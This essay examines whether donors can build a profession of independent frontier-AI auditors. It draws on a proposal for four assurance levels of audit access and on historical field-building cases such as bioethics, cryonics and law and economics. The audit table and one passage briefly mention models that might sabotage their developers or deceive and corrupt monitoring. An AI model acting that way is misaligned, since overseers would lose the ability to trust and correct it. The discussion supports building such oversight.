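# Can Funders Deliberately Build a Field of Independent AI Evaluators and Auditors?

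## What independent AI evaluators do, and what it means to build a field

Independent AI evaluators and auditors are outside organisations that examine advanced AI systems and the frontier AI companies behind them. Frontier AI companies are the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose models. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. Philanthropic donors have paid for most of the first such organisations. Whether donors can turn them into a lasting and trusted profession is becoming a practical question, because six companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*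 (Stan, 2026) reported the agreement.

### Why a company's own checks fall short

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Lead author Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit think tank that, he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, is trying to make such auditing "effective and universal". The paper starts with two weaknesses of self-assessment. First, a company may not understand its own system well enough to foresee how it will fail or how criminals will use it, and close-knit teams tend to stop voicing doubts. Second, the company has a motive not to look closely for problems. It must judge whether a model is safe enough to release while racing to release it, and its managers can press safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early.

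More openness would solve only part of this problem. Some of what outsiders need to know should stay secret, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and much of the rest means little to non-specialists. Financial auditing suggests a solution, in which a qualified outsider reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion. Buyers and insurers would benefit as well as the public, because without a check they trust, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less.

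One alternative is to leave the job to governments. The British and American government institutes for AI testing already examine some models before release, and developers have fixed faults that the institutes found. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and they do not want one institution to hold all oversight of AI. They favour private auditors under public supervision. Their view should be treated with some caution, because several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that do this kind of checking, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. There is decent evidence that outside testing finds real faults, but the claim that private auditors would do better than a well-funded public agency rests mostly on analogy with other industries. The paper's clearest examples of outside testing that changed a product before release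 come from the government institutes.

A December 2025 survey found that independent evaluation was limited in practice. Most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. Those with better access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluator could publish.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

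Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a beginner break into a computer network, and that it would hold back any model that could. An evaluator gives the model a set of hacking tasks and reports how many it completes. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it describes on the version it released, and whether managers followed their own rule after seeing the results. A certifier formally decides whether the company or product meets a published standard and, if it does, issues a certificate that lets the company say so until it expires.

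Brundage and colleagues define these terms slightly differently. Their definition of evaluation covers any measurement or analysis of AI systems or the organisations that run them, so it includes more than testing models. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. A frontier AI audit combines evaluation and verification, and requires deep, secure access to non-public information. It should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

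In their paper, they write little about certification, but they cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, as proof that companies will pay for a certificate when customers avoid goods without one. Certifiers need a settled standard, and the standards for AI were still rudimentary in late 2025.

The paper argues that good model tests don't make audits unnecessary, because of what it calls abstraction errors, in which an examiner is right about the part and wrong about the whole. A company runs many models at once, and outsiders may have tested the best-behaved one. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. Or the company may guard its public product well but its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) badly, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

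### What access buys

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much of what the company says the auditor has to accept without checking. Three terms describe an auditor's access to a model. Black-box access lets the auditor send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights and internal activity, and grey-box access lies somewhere between the two.

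| Level | Length | Access to AI systems | Access to the company | What could still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the model's written reasoning; power to switch off safety filters | Organisation chart, written statements, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between paper and practice; any deliberate concealment |
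| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; power to remove all safeguards | Safety documents, records of decisions, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision, and to interview all relevant staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
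| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspection of weights, training data and hardware | Several independently chosen teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that managers followed the release rule. Neither auditor could rule out deliberate deception by the company. Audits aim to do that from AAL-3 upwards, and AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms-control treaties, with a possible agreement between the United States and China in mind.

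They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every system within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

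The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale. But it also says that frontier AI auditing, as the paper defines it, does not yet exist, and it concedes that some other professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

Field-building becomes relevant at the higher levels. A small group of researchers on a grant can manage a few weeks of model testing, but years of continuous oversight at several companies would take security specialists, interviewers, people who can account for computing use, and an agreed way to judge auditors' competence. From AAL-3 on, the paper also recommends that the money come from someone other than the audited company.

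### How donors build fields

A field is a group of people who share methods, training, journals or standards, and who are recognised by others as authorities on some kind of question. Cardiology is a field, while a dozen people with separate grants to study the heart are not yet one. Field-building is deliberate spending to create or enlarge such a group, rather than to fund individual projects.

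The usual tools for building a field are familiar from any university. Scattered people meet at workshops and conferences. Fellowships and courses bring in newcomers, and professorships (often called chairs) and research centres give them somewhere to make a career. Members of the field use journals to publish their work and judge its quality. Donors use calls for proposals to tell researchers in neighbouring subjects that there is money for them to move into the field.

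Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, reviewed past efforts to build fields. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for its support of research on the risks of advanced AI. He collected candidates from the organisation's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, from *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, from colleagues and from his own reading. He favoured cases that had usable histories and resembled AI risk research as it was in mid-2016. His main finding was that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these methods often work.

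Muehlhauser's survey gives only limited support for that "often". He studied one case, bioethics, fairly thoroughly. His work on the others was quicker and more impressionistic, and he warns that his impressions of them are "even more likely to be mistaken". He limited himself to less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement in the United States. His candidates probably also skew towards successes, since one of his lists came from an almanac of philanthropy, by way of an Open Philanthropy article titled "Philanthropy's Success Stories". He did include two fields that barely grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but the survey doesn't show how many donors paid for the same kinds of workshops and fellowships without result.

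Muehlhauser also finds that fields differ enormously in who funded them, how actively the donors steered, and how much of the growth came from events outside anyone's control. One example is neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics. Twenty-six scholars and thinkers met in 1938 to discuss a book. The economist Friedrich Hayek later persuaded donors to cultivate academics and writers for decades instead of focusing on elections, and by 1980 the movement's ideas dominated economic policy in the United States and Britain. But Muehlhauser suspects that the largest single reason for this success was that the policies favoured big companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them.

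American environmentalism had no such natural funder. Foundations gave seed money to nearly every environmental organisation that began in the 1960s and early 1970s, yet large donors seem to have been involved in very few of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. The movement gained one of its best legal tools almost by accident, through a 1969 law that required federal agencies to study the environmental impact of major projects. The big environmental groups had played almost no part in passing the law, and they noticed only afterwards that they could sue under it.

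### Did the money do it?

When a field grows after a donor funds it, the donor may have caused the growth or may have backed a field that was about to grow anyway. This attribution problem can be hard to resolve, as the case of molecular biology shows.

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and from 1933 to 1951 ran a programme to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records, Weaver and his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological questions. The California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala received major grants. In 1938 Weaver named the work "molecular biology". By the 1950s governments and industry had begun to fund it on a larger scale, and Weaver planned the foundation's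 move from the subject into agriculture. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, published by Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly".

The historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked that view in 1982. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. The foundation sped up the study of life at the molecular scale by moving techniques from physics into biology and giving steady support to well-chosen scientists. But this does not show that it created the discipline, which Abir-Am dates to the 1960s, after the war had changed who paid for science and for what purposes. The historians Yoxen, Olby, Bartels and Fuerst each wrote a reply. García Deister also reports that private foundations were the main source of money for biological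 research in the United States between 1907 and 1945. That makes the early work hard to imagine without them, but it also means that a foundation's name would probably turn up at the start of any branch of biology that later did well.

Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, accepts that the Rockefeller Foundation was vital to the field's early development. It paid for fellowships and international workshops, and it helped scientists who had fled the Nazis to settle elsewhere. Max Delbrück, a Berlin physicist who became one of the founders of molecular biology, came to California on a Rockefeller fellowship. But Hitler caused the exodus, and no grant-maker could have planned on it. Rheinberger also traces many of the discoveries that established the field, from the double helix in 1953 to the deciphering of the first codons, to partnerships between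 two or three researchers from different countries. European governments began to found institutes for molecular biology in the 1960s.

*Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* traces part of the quarrel to historians' disagreement about what "molecular biology" means, which leads some to date its birth to the 1930s and others to the years after the war. Weaver's money was there at the beginning if the field is a way of working, but if it is a discipline with its own institutes and central discoveries, much of the money came twenty years too early to settle whether it created the field. The grants probably made the field emerge earlier and influenced who was in it, by an amount that nobody can now measure.

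A partial remedy is to compare a field that became established with a similar one that did not. If donors paid for fellowships and conferences in both, those cannot fully explain why only one succeeded. No two fields match exactly, and with only a few pairs, luck could explain much of the difference. But the comparison does help direct the search towards factors other than money.

### Four conditions and a test of success

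One of four conditions to look for in these comparisons is a supply of trained people. This depends on a talent pipeline, meaning the courses, fellowships and first jobs through which people enter the field. Donors can fund this more directly than the other three conditions. It will be expensive for AI auditing, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors with expertise in model testing, safety, security and governance, and expect that many organisations will have to subcontract to cover all of these areas.

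Trained people also need clients, so someone other than a donor has to buy the work or require it. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover unaudited models, or a government department might refuse to buy them.

Legitimacy means that outsiders, rivals and the public accept the field as competent and entitled to judge. A donor can pay for work that tends to earn this acceptance, such as careful research and published standards, but cannot pay for the acceptance itself. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would work to government-approved standards and could strike off bad auditors.

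The last condition is that the field can replace its founding donors' money. Funder dependence is the state in which a field would shrink sharply if one or a few donors left. Exit is a founding donor's withdrawal, planned or not, together with the income that replaces its money. Weaver could safely stop funding molecular biology because governments and industry were already supporting it. For AI auditors, the most obvious replacement is the client-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor, but this model brings the conditions into conflict. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandal at Enron, the American energy company, as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a small number of large clients. Frontier AI has few large clients, so replacing donors' money with client fees could make people trust the auditors' judgments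 less.

A field-building effort has succeeded if the field outlasts its donor's funding and its judgments change what others do. A rich foundation can keep an institute, a journal and an annual conference going for decades without anyone outside the field acting on their work. A team of evaluators might also persuade a company to delay a dangerous release this year, then close when its grant runs out. Survival is fairly easy to check, but influence is harder because it requires working out whether the company would have fixed each fault or postponed each release without the evaluators.

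## Bioethics won authority over medicine, while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were shut out

American bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, outlasted its founding donors and changed what hospitals and medical schools do. Before the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. By 1992, a hospital needed a formal way to handle ethical questions to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology also had determined founders and loyal donors, but established scientists in the nearest disciplines refused to associate with them, and neither field grew much over several decades.

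### Doctors lose their monopoly

In the first half of the twentieth century, medical ethics in America largely meant treating patients competently and behaving properly towards colleagues. New machines raised questions that these standards didn't cover. In Seattle, the kidney specialist Belding Scribner developed a permanent shunt, a tube that let a patient have dialysis repeatedly. People with kidney failure could now live for years, but his hospital had far more candidates than its 17 outpatient places. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, which left doctors unsure when a patient was dead.

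Research scandals meanwhile damaged trust in doctors' judgment. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, exposed abuses in experiments on people. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The historian David Rothman argues that many investigators had kept the habits of wartime research, when the emergency seemed to excuse them from asking for consent.

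Leading doctors still wanted no outside help. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission to study the ethics of new medical techniques. Open Philanthropy's notes to Muehlhauser's survey reproduce some of the testimony. Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told the senators that a commission would insult their doctors. His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help, because "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Mondale persisted, and in 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects.

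### The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute

By then donors had paid for two places where theologians and philosophers could work on these questions full time. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, and Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist, founded the Hastings Center in 1969. Their money came from John D. Rockefeller III, Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. Rockefeller advised them to stay out of universities. They had expected a full staff of four or five, but by the end of the 1970s they had 15 people and an annual budget of nearly $1 million. The center published the field's leading journal, and its summer workshops gave many newcomers their first systematic introduction to the subject.

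The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in July 1971, with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. Unlike the founders of the Hastings Center, its founders chose to work within a university. *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia article, recounts that they set up professorships and ran a degree programme with Georgetown's philosophers. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. The foundation also paid for ethics programmes at Harvard's School of Public Health and the University of Wisconsin's medical school. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) describes Hastings and Kennedy as the principal source of academic bioethics in the United States, so having somewhere to work seems to have mattered more than whether it was independent or part of a university.

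Muehlhauser roughly estimates that bioethics received $10–20 million in total from the late 1960s through the 1970s. That figure seems to include federal grants, so private donors may have spent much less. He thinks the funding probably played a major part in a revolution in medical ethics, which would make it one of the better bargains in philanthropy for anyone who approves of the result. He guesses that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, who wrote a history of the field, go further and say it would very likely have been stillborn without foundations and federal agencies. But Muehlhauser also says the funders "got lucky", since they used the usual methods, which have had much smaller effects elsewhere.

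### From scholarship to requirement

The National Commission gave the new scholars a public role, and they already had links to it. Mondale had been one of the first fellows of the Hastings Center. In December 1976 the commission hired Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, and his main job was to write the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He was also writing a textbook at the time, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with his colleague James Childress, and he later said that the report and the book had influenced each other.

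Beauchamp and Childress's textbook came out in 1979, just as medical schools were starting to need one. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. Without required courses there was no market for textbooks, so doctors had not written any. Teachers who suddenly had to cover the subject used Beauchamp and Childress, and a generation of students learned to discuss cases in terms of autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

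Robert Baker, a philosopher and historian of American medical ethics, reports that 84% of medical schools required a course in the subject by 1984. This probably overstates the change. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* cites a 1985 study in which 84% was the share of schools that had "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) adds that the figure covers only the schools that responded. By 1989, 43 of 127 schools had a separate required course in medical ethics, while 100 covered it within other courses. By 2000, the number with a separate required course had risen only to 46.

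In 1985, however, the body that accredits American medical schools added a standard requiring them to teach ethical subjects. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main national organisation of doctors, was one of the body's two sponsors, so organised medicine helped make the outsiders' subject compulsory.

Hospital ethics committees spread after a court misread a physician's article. In 1975 the physician, Karen Teel, suggested that hospitals should share responsibility for hard treatment decisions among people from several professions. A year later the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on Karen Ann Quinlan, a comatose woman whose father wanted doctors to withdraw her ventilator. The judges cited Teel and said that a guardian should make such a decision in consultation with the hospital's "ethics committee". *Institutional Ethics Committees* (Heitman, 1995) explains that they had misread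 Teel and thought hospitals commonly had such a committee.

Few hospitals had an ethics committee when Youngner, Jackson and colleagues surveyed 602 of them for a presidential commission on medical ethics (*Hospital Ethics Committees*, 1983). They found committees in 17 of the 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds, or 4.3%, and in none of the 202 smaller ones. Adjusting for the national mix of hospitals, they estimated that about 1% had one. Seven of the 17 committees were in New Jersey, where the Quinlan ruling applied. Doctors made up more than half of the members, and the average committee reviewed about one case a year.

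The presidential commission encouraged hospitals to set up committees and published a model law. Baker writes that the share of hospitals with a committee had reached 60% by 1985, but he compares this with the 4.3% from a different survey. The 60% comes from hospitals that answered a survey by a society of patient representatives, which had already found committees in 26% of respondents in 1983. The 4.3% comes from Youngner and colleagues, who counted a committee only if it could take part in a decision about a particular patient's life support before the decision was made. They excluded eight of the 25 committees that hospitals first reported. The encyclopedia article *Clinical Ethics* cites another study, in which the share passed 60% by 1987. Growth was fast on any of these counts, but less abrupt than a jump from 4.3% to 60%.

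Hospitals also had reason to want ethics committees as a defense against federal oversight. In 1983 the federal government issued rules that treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as illegal discrimination. The American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics fought the rules and argued that ethics review within each hospital would be more valuable than federal oversight. A court struck down the rules in early 1984. That year, both the hospital association and the AMA called for voluntary ethics committees, which many doctors must have found easier to accept than federal inspectors.

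Legal requirements went further. In 1987 Maryland passed a law requiring hospitals to have an ethics committee, and two years later 55 of the 63 Maryland hospitals that researchers surveyed had one. In Virginia, which the law did not cover, 29 of 114 hospitals had one. In the District of Columbia 14 of 18 did without any such law, so a mandate was not the only way to make committees common. From January 1992 the national body that accredits hospitals required them to have an ethics committee or an equivalent.

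By 1999–2000, 95% of general hospitals in a survey offered ethics consultation or were starting to, according to American Medical News (2008). But the median service had handled only three cases in the previous year.

### Baker's vacuum of authority

Baker argues that American doctors lost control of medical ethics because they had abandoned the subject. In 1903 the AMA revised its code of ethics and left each doctor to interpret the principles by his own conscience, a policy it kept into the 1970s. When dialysis, ventilators and the research scandals arrived, organised medicine had no agreed position to bring to a negotiation with the government. Legislators, officials and judges needed answers, so they turned to the former theologians, philosophers and lawyers who could offer them.

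Baker supports this by comparing America with Europe, where countries had the same machines and were just as troubled by them, but medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated euthanasia practice directly with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in the major decisions. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited scarce dialysis to younger patients. On Baker's account, European bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. New technology and public alarm therefore can't fully explain what happened in America, since Europe had both.

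The surgeons' outspokenness at the 1968 hearings is a weak objection to Baker, because they mostly insisted on their right to decide and said little about how they would do so, which is roughly the gap he describes. A stronger objection is that Europe and the United States differed in many other ways. For example, a national health service can ration treatment discreetly, while an American hospital that turned patients away might have had to explain itself to a court or a newspaper.

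Mohr's largely favourable review, *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, raises two further problems. Baker never says who belonged to "the medical profession" at different times, so it is unclear whose failure he is describing. He also shows how formal codes changed but says almost nothing about whether ordinary doctors followed them. If most doctors had always ignored the AMA's code, its retreat in 1903 may have mattered less than Baker thinks.

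According to Mohr's review, Baker also argues that bioethicists won acceptance partly because their answers suited everybody, including the medical profession they were supposed to restrain. Hospitals could use the concept of brain death to decide when to switch off a ventilator. Informed consent gave researchers and doctors a procedure to follow and some legal cover if they followed it. The public felt protected because the advice came from people with no apparent stake in the matter.

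In this account, donors played an important but limited role. They could not have created the vacancy, but they made sure that when Congress and the courts looked for experts, a few dozen people had spent years preparing and had a journal, a library and, soon, a textbook.

### After the foundations left

Callahan recalled that none of the large national foundations that backed Hastings in its early years regularly made bioethics grants after the 1980s. Between 1995 and 1998, only about 5% of the 1,000 largest American foundations gave anything to the field, and just one, the Greenwall Foundation, had a programme devoted to it. Bioethics survived because its scholars had found other employers. Dozens of new centres had opened, almost all in universities, and medical schools needed people to teach the required material.

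The new employers also influenced which questions bioethicists asked. In 1973, Callahan wanted bioethicists to help doctors make decisions, but also to ask what advances in biology would mean for society (Schütz 2023, *Strategic Ambiguity*). The second kind of work declined. Decades later, Callahan complained that the field had turned to matters such as improving consent forms, and he admitted that it had been harder to raise money for the broader questions. Schütz thinks Callahan was partly responsible, because his own programme had told bioethicists to start from the problems doctors believed they had.

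A sharper criticism concerns money from industry. Fox and Swazey list drug, medical device and genetic engineering companies among the field's more recent funders. Critics, including the philosopher Carl Elliott, have argued that a bioethicist who takes a drug company's money will hesitate to condemn it, while the company gets to look responsible. An ethicist on a hospital's payroll has a similar problem when the hospital is at fault. Defenders reply that companies and hospitals face real moral questions and will settle them with or without advice. They say an ethicist who refuses to work with these institutions gives up any influence, and that disclosure and a contract protecting the adviser's freedom to speak can limit the conflict of interest.

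The critics are surely right that the incentive exists, but the evidence is too thin to show how often it has changed a bioethicist's advice. Fox and Swazey knew of no research that compared the field's sources of funding over time, let alone what bioethicists wrote under each. Some findings fit the critics' suspicion but may have other causes. *Bioethics Education* reports that medical-school courses gave little attention to the ethical problems raised by the drug industry, but it links this gap to a general neglect of anything remote from patient care. In the survey by Youngner and colleagues, 60% of committees named legal protection for the hospital and its staff as a major benefit, and they rated themselves as less effective at helping patients and families to influence decisions. But doctors dominated those early committees regardless of who was paying.

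### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures when today's medicine can no longer keep them alive, hoping that doctors in the far future will revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies such as Alcor had preserved only about 250 people. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology in a 1986 book. He imagined tiny machines called assemblers that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

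Muehlhauser finds the same pattern in the histories of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. The advocates wrote for the general public before doing much technical work, and attracted a lot of press. They were also dismissive of the scientists closest to them, who were cryobiologists for cryonics and chemists for nanotechnology. Those scientists resented that an unproven idea got more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that it was also getting a lot of money. The advocates had antagonised the people they could most naturally have recruited as colleagues.

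According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. By his account, the cryobiologists' professional societies denied promotion to members with links to cryonics or asked them to resign, and changed their bylaws to bar new members with such links. Cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. They wrote to the California board that oversees funeral directors and embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. Darwin was on the losing side, and Muehlhauser warns that his account may be biased.

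Drexler's exclusion was more public. In December 2003 the journal *Chemical and Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters in which Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, told Drexler that molecular assembly was impossible and accused him of frightening people with the idea that runaway assemblers might consume the planet. Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law that provided $3.7 billion for research at the molecular scale. Open Philanthropy's notes quote the writer Ed Regis, who says that the bill at one stage seemed likely to make Drexler's agenda a national scientific priority. The final law set aside no money for molecular manufacturing, and most of the funding went to new materials made by variations on ordinary chemistry.

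### Were the claims simply implausible?

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may instead have grown slowly because the scientists who doubted them were right. Muehlhauser concedes that doubts about whether patients could be revived and assemblers built may explain all of the slow growth, and he is very uncertain whether the feuds made any difference.

Funders backed neighbouring work that seemed to succeed, which supports this view. *The Ethical, Legal, and Policy Challenges of Stopping Biological Time* (2025) describes how, from the middle of the twentieth century, scientists learned to freeze living material and revive it later. Sperm banking was an early result, but conventional methods reached their limits with solid organs. The difficulty of freezing even one organ gave biologists good reason to doubt that anyone would revive a whole person. Nanotechnology divided along similar lines.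 According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the vast majority of research under that name looks for uses for tiny particles or develops new materials, some of which are already in consumer products.

Implausibility is a weaker explanation for the campaign Darwin describes, because scientists can ignore an idea they think is hopeless, and professional societies rarely rewrite their bylaws over one. The publicity and the insults may have turned disbelief into active opposition. Even so, the weakness of the claims probably explains most of the failure, and it may explain nearly all of it for cryonics, since nobody could demonstrate a revival.

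Bioethicists never had to pass a comparable test, because their arguments were about what doctors ought to do and could not be disproved in a laboratory. That makes them an awkward comparison for a field that makes factual claims. The comparison still has some value because bioethicists also faced hostility from the people they wanted to advise. Barnard and Wangensteen were about as dismissive of philosophers in 1968 as Smalley was of Drexler in 2003. Bioethicists sought publicity too, and the Kennedy Institute produced television programmes, but it was building a research library and teaching graduate students at the same time.

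The clearest difference is that bioethicists could gain authority without doctors' approval. Senators, judges and accreditors had authority over medicine and wanted help using it, so they could give bioethicists a role that surgeons would have refused them. Cryonicists had no comparable group to appeal to, because a court or regulator that wanted to know whether a frozen body could be revived would have asked cryobiologists. Donors helped keep cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades, but their money did not change who was entitled to judge these fields' claims.

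These three cases cannot show whether the advocates would have done better by being more polite. Answering that would require comparing them with a similarly speculative field whose founders did the laboratory work first and stayed on good terms with neighbouring fields, and Muehlhauser's survey does not include one.

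## Law and economics flourished, while the first business-backed conservative law firms did not

In the 1970s American conservatives tried two ways to gain influence over the law. The legal scholar Henry Manne taught economics to law professors and judges, while other conservatives founded non-profit law firms to fight regulation in court. Both efforts took money from companies and from the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grant-maker. By the end of the 1980s many leading American law schools had programmes in Manne's subject, law and economics. Many of the law firms had failed, and foundations had stopped supporting others. The two efforts shared a cause, a decade and some donors, so they are a closer match than bioethics and cryonics. The comparison is still imperfect, because building an academic subject is different from building a group of law firms.

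### How Manne and Olin built a subject

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to explain legal rules and to judge whether they are efficient. Suppose a factory owner could spend $1,000 on a precaution that removes a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 accident. The expected loss is $5,000, so on this view he is negligent if he skips the precaution. Similarly, the penalty for a crime multiplied by the chance of getting caught should exceed what the criminal expects to gain. If police catch half as many thieves, the penalty must double to deter theft as well as before.

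Law and economics began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Friedrich Hayek arranged for a foundation, the Volker Fund, to help bring Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, to the university. The scholars who followed had little competition. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining why everyone in it was wrong. Baird said he had earned tenure by telling bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Unusually, donors who paid for fellowships in such a subject could expect quick results.

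Manne did most of the organising. In 1974 he opened the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, and later moved it to Emory and then to George Mason University. He ran several-week courses in economics for law professors, and courses in law for economists. The Olin Fellows programme helped economics students take a law degree. In 1976 he started a course for federal judges.

Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) is the standard history of these efforts, and Muehlhauser reports its figures. Of the 33 Olin fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had taken one of Manne's courses. Those judges included 67 on the federal courts of appeals and two future Supreme Court justices, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

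The Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and then developed its own strategy. In the early 1980s it began paying for programmes, and sometimes centres, at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto followed between 1986 and 1989.

From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million (more than $9 million in 2017 dollars) to law and economics, which Teles considers the most successful intellectual movement in American law in thirty years. That total understates what funders spent on the field, because it excludes companies' gifts to Manne and Olin's later grants. Olin remained the field's main philanthropic funder for years after 1989.

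Winning over law professors may also matter less than it seems. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of Teles's book, ranks academic law and economics as the least important of the three parts of the conservative legal movement, behind the law firms and the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. If judges had gone on deciding cases as before, the field would have survived but failed the harder test of changing what others do.

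### Did the course change judges' decisions?

Manne claimed that the course had a diffuse effect and no direct impact on how judges decided cases, according to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu (2026) tested this in *Ideas Have Consequences* by following judges before and after they attended.

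The course lasted two weeks and took place at a beachside hotel. Manne's center paid all the expenses, and judges could bring their families. The lecturers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and his more liberal rival Paul Samuelson. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, partly to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges whom particular donors wanted to reach. From 1977 to the late 1980s he had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on luck, which makes it easier to measure the course's effect.

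Judges who sign up for an economics course may differ from those who never do, so Ash and colleagues compared attenders only with other attenders. For example, one judge might take the course in 1980 and a colleague on the same court in 1985. If the first judge's votes shift after 1980 and the colleague's don't, the course is a plausible cause. Courts mostly assign cases at random, so a different mix of cases is unlikely to explain the shift. The data covered about 200,000 appeal-court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

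They measured economic language with software that learns which words tend to appear in similar contexts. They scored each written opinion by how close its wording was to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs".

| What changed after the course | Size of the change | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal judges' opinions | Up about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
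| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Some signs of a shift before the course |
| Share of convicted defendants sent to prison | Up about 6 percentage points | No clear effect for drug crimes |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% | Depends more on how the analysis is done |
| Appeal judges' conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 percentage points within six years | Small sample, imprecise estimate |

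The sentencing result is the most surprising, because Manne's lecturers said little about criminal law. Judges may have picked up the general idea that higher penalties deter crime. Friedman used to open his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs, which would fit the weaker result for drug crimes.

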